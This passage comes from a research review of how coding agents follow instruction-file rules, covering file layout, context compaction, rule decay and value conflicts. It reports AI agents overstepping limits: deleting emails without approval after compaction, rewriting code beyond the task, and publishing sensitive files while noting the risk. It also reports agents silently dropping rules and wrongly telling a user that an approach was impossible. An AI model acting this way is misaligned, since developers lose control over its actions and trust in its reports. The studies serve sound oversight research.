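All four versions require the same comment, so Claude Sonnet 5's fall from 71.6% to 17.3% can't be due to an inability to write it. The double negative in the prohibition may have been harder to interpret, but even with the direct wording, which leaves little to interpret, Claude Sonnet 5 left out at least one comment in more than a quarter of sessions. These omissions are good evidence of governance deficiency, since the rule was in a file that the harness loads and following it took almost no skill.

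The results for the two open-weight models are harder to explain, because the researchers ran those models only in qwen-code and could not separate the model's effect from the harness's. The study also used only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the wording of that sentence.

### Length, position and contradictory rules

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a similar marker, `// @tracked`, to test how the layout of instruction files affects compliance. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five tasks in a website template. Without an instruction file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the marker, so the file must have caused the compliance in the other sessions.

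McMillan varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent and present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

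None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect. The evidence that length and contradiction make no difference is fairly strong. Under McMillan's assumptions about the likely size of an effect, the data were about 10 times more probable if length had no effect than if it had one, and about 19 times for contradiction. Agents added the marker just as often when a contradictory rule told them to keep all such comments out of function bodies.

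The evidence on the rule's position and the number of files is weaker. Compliance was about 6 points lower with the rule on the last line than on the second, and about 6 points lower with four files than with one. The margin of error on each difference is also about 6 points, so the true drop could be between zero and about 12 points. The experiment therefore doesn't support McMillan's conclusion that it rules out effects of more than about 6 points. The results also can't be extended to files of several thousand lines, or to long sessions in which the harness compacts the context.

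The task affected compliance more than the layout did. Agents included the comment in 84.4% of functions when they built a button component, 71.3% when they built an analytics page and 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that consisted mainly of changing existing code, which might explain its low figure, but one task isn't enough to establish that. Compliance also fell on average as an agent wrote more functions in a session.

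A more capable model did not always comply more often. With the same file and harness version, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, added the comment to 54.9% of functions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code, and its figure excludes trials in which it asked a question instead of writing code.

In 112 of the main runs, the agent mentioned the instruction, so it had clearly read the rule. It still left the comment out of 28% of the functions in those runs.

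### Better task results are not better compliance

After McMillan controlled for differences between tasks, compliance with the marker rule had no detectable relationship with the share of tests the code passed. An instruction file can therefore improve compliance without improving the software, and the reverse is also possible.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured only whether agents solved the task. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified three times and kept 58 that it had solved once or twice, because rules could plausibly change the outcome on these tasks. The agent then attempted each one without rules and with seven different sets of rules.

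| Rules in the instruction file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Best-practice rules chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three files drawn at random from a public collection | 63.8% |
| Rules from popular projects | 60.3% |
| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
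| Original CLAUDE.md files, with no conversion from other formats | 56.9% |

The random files contained real rules from other projects. Since they helped as much as the expert rules, Zhang and colleagues suggest that almost any structured set of instructions prompts the model to work more carefully. If so, a file could improve an agent's results even when the agent follows none of its rules. The researchers did not check whether the agents followed the rules.

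The benefit is uncertain. None of the seven rule sets, taken individually, did significantly better than the empty file. The paper's evidence for a benefit is that all seven did better, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven were compared with the same baseline, so one unlucky set of runs without rules would make every rule set look helpful. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules. Against that baseline, the expert and random rules would have gained only 3.5 percentage points, and four of the seven sets would have done worse than no rules.

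The paper's title comes from a test of 18 rules, in which the researchers removed one rule at a time and reran 35 tasks. Results got worse when they removed any of three prohibitions, such as the one against refactoring unrelated code, and improved when they removed any of four positive commands, such as the one to follow the existing code style. But they counted any change of more than 5 points as an effect, and with 35 tasks that can be a difference of two tasks. The ban on unrelated refactoring had the largest effect, a net difference of seven tasks, but even that would not remain significant after correcting for 18 comparisons.

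This result is compatible with Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, in which prohibitive wording did poorly, because their prohibition required the agent to do something extra, while the three useful prohibitions required it to do less. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues' finding is no reason to delete a style rule. A consistent style helps the people who maintain the code later, and SWE-bench's tests do not measure that benefit.

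*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that a project's own AGENTS.md file had no measurable benefit for task success. The study used up to 17 real tasks from three repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of tasks without the file and 55.6% with it, while GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The study was so small that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

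Khatri also examined runs that failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not information about the project. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. The AGENTS.md file contained nothing that would have corrected that choice.

One repository's AGENTS.md file seemed to change how one agent worked. The file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, compared with 3.67 without it. This result comes from only a few tasks, but a task success score would not show this kind of effect.

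*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) similarly reports that instruction files generated by a language model changed agents' behaviour and raised costs but did not significantly improve accuracy. According to Voria et al., the same study found that agents used tools named in the file far more often than other tools.

### When agents obey an outdated file

Following an instruction file can also make the software worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might require `print` for status messages in a project that had switched to a logging library. Agents then had to add a feature that required choosing between the two conventions four or five times.

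The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices (86.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and 93.9% for GPT-6 Sol in Codex). These rates are far above the 59.8% average in real commits. The agents' own habits can't explain them, because each convention appeared in the file for some projects and in the code for others. The models were newer than most of those in the other experiments, but the conditions also favoured compliance, because the projects were small and the agents could not add the feature without making the choices that the rules governed.

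Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and mostly followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs because Codex had applied a written rule too widely.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It told agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and every run passed the tests. This explicit priority rule had a much larger effect than any layout change in McMillan's experiment.

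The sentence telling an agent to follow the existing code would do harm in a project where the instruction file is right but the code doesn't yet follow it. For example, if a team has just banned database imports from its interface code but hasn't removed the old ones, the agent might add more. This is fairly common, judging by how many dependency rules Ghimire and Damian found already broken on the day developers wrote them.

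## Rules that fade during long sessions

In most of these experiments, the agent did one fairly short task with the rules freshly loaded. During a job that lasts hours, a coding agent can follow a rule at the start and break it near the end, either because compaction has removed the rule or because the rule has less influence as other text accumulates.

### How compaction removes a rule

Suppose the developer who wants the invoice button types one more rule at the start of the session: the agent must not change the structure of the invoice table. The rule could disappear as follows:

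1. The session grows with every file the agent opens and every command it runs, until it nears the limit at which the harness compacts.
2. The harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the session.
3. The model records the goal, the changed files and the next steps. It leaves out the rule about the invoice table, which hasn't come up for hours.
4. The harness discards the old conversation and starts a new context from the summary.
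5. The agent finds that the PDF needs a date the table doesn't store, so it adds a column.

At that point, nothing in the agent's context forbids the new column. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents build each summary on the previous one, so, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, repeated compaction can only discard more. The rule returns only if it also exists somewhere else, such as in a file that the harness reloads.

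Most sessions are never compacted. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding-agent sessions, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of them (18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude). Those sessions were compacted 3.7 times on average. Newer Claude models can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words), which postpones compaction, but Anthropic's documentation says that it works the same way at the larger limit.

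### Rule-breaking before and after compaction

Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. The paper's title, *Governance Decay*, refers to the loss of rules through compaction, which is a narrower problem than governance deficiency.

Each of the nine tasks gives the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then a long series of harmless requests. The last request is for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The agent must respond with a single tool call, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule. Chen ran every task three times per condition with each of seven models, so each percentage below is based on 27 runs.

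| Model | Violations with no rule | With the rule in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| **All models** | **47%** | **0%** | **30%** |

The models followed the rules in all 189 runs that had the rules in context, so inability can't explain the violations after compaction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rules more often after compaction than when they had never received them. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look routine. But DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 runs after compaction and in 10 when it had never received them, a difference that could easily be chance.

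Violations of five company-specific rules, such as a spending limit and an approved deployment region, rose from 0% to 50%. Violations of four general safety rules, such as a ban on deleting a production database, rose only to 6%, because models often refuse such requests without being told to. Most project rules in software resemble the company-specific ones. For example, a model has no reason to avoid a popular PDF library unless it is told that the project hasn't approved it.

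Chen also tested whether the missing text caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when it received a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also broke no rules in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the conversation was not the cause.

### The summary writer and the compaction method

In another experiment, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows violations of the five company-specific rules, with 15 runs for each combination.

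| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

No model broke the rule in more than 13% of runs when it worked from a summary by GLM. But GLM broke it in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. Its clean record in the main test therefore came from the summaries it wrote.

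The acting model also affected the violation rate, but less than the model that wrote the summaries. Averaged over the three acting models, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the three summary writers, it ranged from 29% with Claude acting to 55% with DeepSeek acting.

Chen compared four ways of compacting a conversation:

| Compaction method | Violations |
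|---|---|
| Keep only the most recent turns | 38% |
| Summarise in stages (hierarchical) | 36% |
| Have a model write one summary | 26% |
| Keep the oldest and the most recent turns | 0% |

The last method did well because the rule was in the oldest turn. It could still discard a rule that a developer added halfway through a session.

Violations also rose with repeated compaction, from 0% before the first round to 78% after four. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

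The 30% rate in the main test is not a good estimate for coding sessions. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit on summaries. A coding harness normally allows much longer ones, although it also has far more to summarise. None of the nine tasks involves writing code, though several use database commands. The agent also had to respond with a single tool call, so it couldn't reread a project file or ask the user first.

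### What summaries leave out of coding sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing real software work in the OpenCode harness. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent can run an existing program but can't see its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The first message sets three rules: don't copy the original, use the internet, or build a wrapper around the original program. Another model checked each summary for these rules.

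| Model | Average rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The models lost these rules even though the harness prompted them to include constraints that should persist. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary in a run and 1.93 from the tenth. Part of that increase probably comes from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often and so wrote most of the later summaries.

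Compaction harmed task capability much less than rule-following. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on the benchmarks whether the harness compacted often or rarely. After a compaction, an agent can reread its code from disk, but these rules existed only in the conversation. A company that judged long sessions by whether the software worked could therefore miss that the agent had stopped following the rules.

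However, Salle and colleagues did not show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction.

The researchers also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept them. Overall, 19% were missing, or 24.5% when a second judge model did the check. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

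Wang, Zhang and colleagues found heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They took 126 constraints from GitHub issues and compacted the records of the coding agents that had worked on those issues. The records averaged about 104,000 tokens, and the best method kept 28.6% of the constraints. They mainly used smaller open-weight models to write the summaries, which may explain much of the difference from the Claude Code sessions.

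They also tested what an agent does after losing a rule, though with email instead of code. A user asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without approval. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%).

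When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. The summary may also have misdescribed the task, which repeating the rule does not correct. In one session, the summary changed a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails and spam.

### Why the harness shares the fault

When an agent adds a column to the invoice table because its summary omitted the rule against doing so, the model is not disregarding an instruction at that point. It is much like an agent that never found the rule, except that the developer did provide the rule and the agent's own software discarded it.

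The model is partly at fault if it wrote the summary and left out a rule it was prompted to keep. But the harness determines when to compact, which model writes the summary, how long the summary can be and what to reload afterwards. These choices can change the result even when the acting model stays the same. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in Chen's main test, but it did in 14 of 20 runs when Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents.

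An evaluation of the whole agent should still count the violation, since the user gets the harness and the model together. But that score does not measure the model's willingness to follow rules.

Coding harnesses handle this problem differently. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, Codex can restore the initial context after compaction, and Gemini CLI is the only surveyed agent that checks its own summary. Claude Code rereads the main instruction file after compaction, along with up to five files it recently read or edited. But according to Anthropic's documentation, compaction summarises away rules that apply only to certain files or folders. Those rules load again when the agent next opens a matching file.

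That is usually soon enough, but not always. Suppose the ban on importing database code into the user interface is in an instruction file in the database folder. After compaction, an agent that opens only interface files won't receive the ban, even though it applies to the agent's work.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

A harness can avoid relying on the summary by storing the rules separately and adding them back, word for word, after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The stored rule was only about 47 tokens long. The method still worked when Chen stored 15 irrelevant rules alongside it.

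The stored rule did not make agents refuse legitimate requests. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation. But this method requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it can't preserve unstated expectations.

The harness also has to find the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting constraint into a separate list. Across three sets of long conversations, the list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, while ordinary summaries kept 1% to 12%. The researchers then gave a model two possible responses, only one of which followed the constraint. The model chose the compliant response 93% to 96% of the time when it had the list and about 54% of the time when it had only the summary, compared with 50% expected by chance.

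Saving the old conversation to disk is less dependable, because an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to search for it. Another approach is to keep all of the user's messages and discard bulkier material. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) tested their own compaction method, which keeps every message between the user and the agent but drops tool output.

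The test came from a real software task in which a simulated user worked with an agent running Qwen3.8-27B. The agent had found a way to do what the user wanted, but after a compaction it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. Anyone who saw only that answer might have concluded that the agent couldn't do the task.

Woolford and Suzuki replayed the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each method. With their own method, the agent kept to its original plan about twice as often as with an ordinary summary or a rival method. Without compaction, it kept to the plan in all 15 runs. Their method also had an advantage with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The experiment measured whether agents kept to a plan, not whether they followed rules, but a method that keeps every user message will also keep any rule the user typed.

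### Rules that stay in context but lose influence

An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in conversations without compaction and concluded that prohibitions lose their effect over a conversation while instructions to do something keep theirs.

Each model investigated a fictional failure in a web application, using tools that returned prepared logs and files. In the second turn, it read a policy with eight rules about its replies. Three rules required an opening label, a closing tag and an incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The user then kept telling the model to continue, and asked for a full report on the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program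 checked the report against all eight rules.

Gamage reports per-rule results for only four of the models. The table compares the ban on bullet points with the requirement to include the incident number, and each percentage is based on 30 trials.

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
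| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 fit the title's claim on these two rules. Nemotron 120B fits it less well because its compliance with the ban partly recovered. Gemma 4 31B's compliance did not decline.

The other rules give the claim less support. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, but all four models followed each of the other three bans at least 87% of the time at every point. Qwen included the required closing tag in fewer than half of its reports throughout. Most of the evidence that prohibitions fade comes from a single rule about bullet points.

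For the remaining eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of reports that broke at least one rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, so its compliance could not get worse by this measure.

To rule out difficulty as the explanation, Gamage compared two rules labelled as hard, including the incident number and avoiding bullet points. By turn 25, Mistral included the number in every trial but avoided bullets in only 20%. But the labels were Gamage's own judgement, and copying a number that appears in every earlier reply is arguably much easier than writing a long report without bullets. Compliance with the ban on "however", which Gamage labelled as easy, stayed high in the same trials, as one would expect if difficulty mattered.

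Gamage also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. One version of the experiment added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens, and another added neutral descriptions of roughly the same length. The cloud descriptions led to more rule-breaking, so Gamage attributes 62% of the added failures in one model and all of them in the other to content. Neither model is in the table, so the cause of the decline in Mistral and Qwen remains unknown.

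One possible cause is that a model copies its own earlier replies. Those replies contain the incident number, which makes the model more likely to include it again. Replies that obey the ban on bullet points contain nothing comparable to copy, and once the model has used bullet points, it may copy those too. Gamage considers this possible but favours another explanation, that the model gives the policy less weight as more text follows it. The experiment could not show which explanation is correct.

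The setting resembles an outage investigation, but the models wrote no software and the rules covered only the format of their replies. The conversations reached about 35,000 tokens, which is short for a coding session.

In McMillan's Claude Code sessions, which are closer to software work, compliance with an instruction to do something also faded. With each further function in a session, the odds that the agent included the required marker comment fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that included the comment 80% of the time at first would include it about 69% of the time ten functions later.

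The decline varied by task and was steepest when agents built the analytics page. In that task's component files, which hold reusable parts of the interface, compliance fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. Compliance did not decline steadily when agents added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test, but it appeared in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6 as well as Sonnet 4.6.

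These agents had the rule, understood it and had already followed it in the same session. Their later omissions are better evidence of governance deficiency than a breach after compaction, when the agent may no longer have the rule. An agent can also stop following a rule during a session because the rule conflicts with a value the model learned in training, rather than because text has accumulated.

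Gamage recommends repeating the rules at intervals, about every ten turns for Mistral Large 3. No version of the experiment did this, so its benefit there is untested. A static check can also detect a marker comment easily, and it works as well on the fiftieth function as on the first.

### Changes of manner in real coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used much more realistic sessions, but measured how models express themselves instead of whether they follow rules. Its 57 sessions came from people using Claude Code and Codex, and 48 of them were for software engineering. The longest had 2,484 user turns, and there were 169 compactions across all the sessions.

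The researchers copied each session at several points, added an unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model likes best, and gave it to a model. A model might reply that it has no preferences at the start of a session but answer "Python" after hours of debugging. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

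In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on questions about coding and preferences after the real text. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's score dropped by an average of only 0.165 points, and five judge models gave conflicting results on whether there was a drop. In a later test of newer models, scores dropped by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost not at all for GPT-6.

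The change in manner was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and did not grow after that. Compaction barely affected it, with an average change of 0.03 points. This is consistent with the evidence that compaction removes rules, because a model can lose a specific instruction and keep the same tone.

ContextEcho also includes a small test of whether a model follows an instruction to reply with one command and no introduction. Four Anthropic models broke this instruction more often after text from the real session than after the meaningless text, while many newer models followed it almost every time. But the instruction came immediately before the reply, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent would still follow a rule it received hours earlier.

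## Rules that conflict with a model's trained values

A coding agent may break a rule that is still in its context because the rule goes against a preference the model learned in training. For example, a model that has learned to protect passwords may leave a password out of a file even though the project's rules require the file to include it.

In March 2026, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested how coding agents handle rules that conflict with their trained values, in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Goal drift is an agent's departure from the objective in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues had measured it in simulated stock trading in a 2025 *Technical Report*.

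### An experiment with opposite rules

Saebo and colleagues gave an agent a small codebase with a mandatory rule in its AGENTS.md file, which the OpenCode harness added to the system prompt. The agent then received 12 requests, each for new functionality in a particular file. They randomized the order of the requests for each run, so a rise in violations during a session can't be due to harder requests coming last.

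Each rule favoured one of two competing values. The researchers also wrote a reversed version that favoured the other value:

| Values | Rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience and security | Write the passwords of test accounts into the source code | Keep those passwords out of the source code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on the login check at the system's entry point | Check the user's login again before every sensitive operation |
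| Utility and privacy | Send user records to the data pipeline with personal details intact | Anonymise every record first |

The instructions were hard to misunderstand. In the password experiment, AGENTS.md contained the exact code that the agent had to put in each of the 12 files.

Half the runs used an ordinary codebase as a baseline. In the other half, the code contained comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual suggestion to a notice about a regulator's inquiry. Three small models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, completed ten runs in every condition, for a total of 360 runs.

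After each request, a program searched the code for a pattern that showed which value the agent had favoured. In the privacy experiment, it checked whether the agent had set the `anonymize` option to true or false. In the password experiment, it recorded a violation if the code contained none of the required passwords. If the agent refused a request, the program recorded neither compliance nor a violation.

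### Which rules the agents dropped

The agents dropped rules that opposed security or privacy more readily than rules that supported them. The clearest case was the efficiency rule, which GPT-5 mini broke more and more often when comments argued for security. By the ninth request, it broke the rule in all ten runs. The increase is clear, but with so few runs, the true rate at that point could still be about 70% (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028).

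GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to send complete user records in the baseline, but broke it almost every time under pressure from comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved strongly towards privacy under pressure, and both models broke the password rule increasingly often. Both models drifted very little when the rules were reversed to favour security or privacy.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 barely drifted in any of the efficiency and security conditions. All of Grok's violations in those conditions came from a single run, in which it broke the rule at every request. Grok also departed from the general pattern by breaking the privacy rule when given comments in favour of complete data. It told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok may have had weaker safety training than the other two.

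Trained values may be only part of the explanation. The comments may have pushed harder for privacy than against it, because a notice about a regulator is a stronger argument for privacy than a complaint about lost data is for keeping personal details. An agent might also treat an official-looking notice as a newer instruction that replaces the rule. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any of the rules, which suggests its values alone were seldom enough to override one.

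Saebo and colleagues used one harness, so their results may not apply to the same models in Codex or Claude Code. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found that changing only the harness altered the values an agent favoured about as much as switching model families did.

### Planned violations and suspected capability failures

The pattern match could detect a violation but not its cause, so Saebo and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare each file before and after the agent's changes. It judged the changes against the rule and labelled them "complied", "conscious drift", "capability failure" or "ambiguous". "Conscious drift" required visible evidence that the agent meant to break the rule. In one case, Grok acknowledged the anonymisation policy in its code comments, then overrode it because an analytics lead had supposedly asked for complete data.

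The judge's ratings confirmed GPT-5 mini's rise in violations under the efficiency rule, with openly planned violations going from 0% at the first request to 100% by the ninth. Lack of ability does not explain this well, because the model had followed the same rule earlier in the session.

In the baseline for the password rule, the pattern match recorded more violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok as the session went on, but the judge did not find matching evidence of a plan to break the rule. Saebo and colleagues therefore suspect that the agents broke the rule because of limited capability.

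This is a rare attempt to separate the two causes within the same runs, but the lack of a stated plan does not show that the agent was unable to comply. An agent can deliberately leave out a password without writing down why, which would leave the judge with little evidence of intent. The agent may also have lost track of the rule, as McMillan's agents did with a harmless marker comment.

Inability seems the least likely of these explanations. The agent only had to copy a block of code from AGENTS.md, and a model that can do this at the second request should still be able to at the tenth. The judge's labels are also uncertain. It recognised intentional violations inconsistently, so Saebo and colleagues used the pattern match as their main measure.

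### Neutral rules and real sessions

Saebo and colleagues tested only values related to safety, and they don't know whether agents would show the same asymmetry between, for example, readability and performance. Agents also often break ordinary rules when there is no such conflict. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of instruction-following in coding agents, the failure rate was 23.8% for rules that required an action or a minimum and 20.8% for rules that forbade an action or set a maximum. A high violation rate is therefore weak evidence of a value conflict unless agents violate the opposite rule much less often.

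Conflicts with an agent's own preferences also seem uncommon in daily use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's work. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.3% of these episodes. The paper attributed 73.7% of those violations to a failure to follow instructions, and only about 5% to the agent's default behaviour overriding the developer's stated preference.

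These defaults were mostly mundane. Some agents added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal, and others refused to use a model that they wrongly treated as unavailable. The causes were assigned by a model whose labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. The study also can't count departures that developers never noticed, and developers may rarely complain about an agent that quietly makes code more secure.

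### Later tests on other models and tasks

GPT-5 mini, which abandoned the efficiency rule, was more consistent in a stock-trading simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions. GPT-5 mini and the other newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

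Several newer models drifted when they took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already departed from the goal. Part of GPT-5 mini's apparent drift in this test came from an unclear instruction. It consistently met the goal once the prompt stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including shares it already held. A vague rule can therefore make an agent appear to prefer a competing value.

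Stronger models do not always favour security. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, an error that can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and the agent had to write the missing code from a short description. The tasks in each pair differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

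On average, the agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. In a second experiment, agents using three of the models built web backends alongside existing applications that they did not need for the task. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure backends was only 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no existing applications.

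Telling agents to follow the style of the existing code made them copy its flaws more often. Warning them about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. An ordinary style rule can therefore lead an agent to write insecure code.

When the researchers later asked the agents to review their flawed C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choices, the agents attributed the flawed code to an example elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. But an agent that finds a flaw on request may not have noticed it while writing the code, so these results are weaker evidence that the agents deliberately departed from the rules than a plan written beforehand.

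An agent can also recognise a security problem and proceed anyway. In one case in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K3, running in Codex, had to make a company's internal support files available without a login. In its quoted reasoning, the agent said that the change would expose sensitive customer data and that it should pause in such a situation. It then noted that the harness had told it to work autonomously and never ask for approval, and it published the files. It recommended a security review only afterwards, in its final report.

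### Should an agent obey a bad rule?

Some of the rules in Saebo and colleagues' experiment were worse than others. A good engineer would challenge an order to write passwords into source code, because anyone who gets the code, or an old copy of it, also gets the passwords. Competent engineers could disagree about whether the login check at the entry point is enough. The rule about user records cited an authorised agreement for processing raw data, so its merits depend on a legal document the agent couldn't inspect.

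Counting every departure from a rule as a fault would reward blind obedience. Models can also defer to rules too much. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) argues that some rules do not deserve compliance, such as those that are deeply unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. It found that models often refused to help users get around such rules. In 57.5% of cases, models engaged with the reason the rule was indefensible but still declined to help.

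An agent that objects to a rule has at least three options. It can break the rule without saying so, object openly, or escalate the decision to someone with authority over the rule.

**Silent departure** prevents the harm immediately. If the agent leaves the password out, nobody can steal it from the code, and the developer doesn't have to answer a question about a problem with an obvious solution. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a more trivial example, in which a model does simple arithmetic itself even though its instructions require a calculator tool. The developer can then no longer tell which instructions the model treats as optional, though the shortcut may seem useful if the answer is right.

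The agent may also be wrong about the rule. The test accounts might have no access to real data, and the automated tests might fail without the passwords. An attacker could also persuade the agent to abandon a legitimate rule by adding a false security warning to the code. If the agent doesn't say that it has abandoned a rule, the person responsible may not find out until something breaks.

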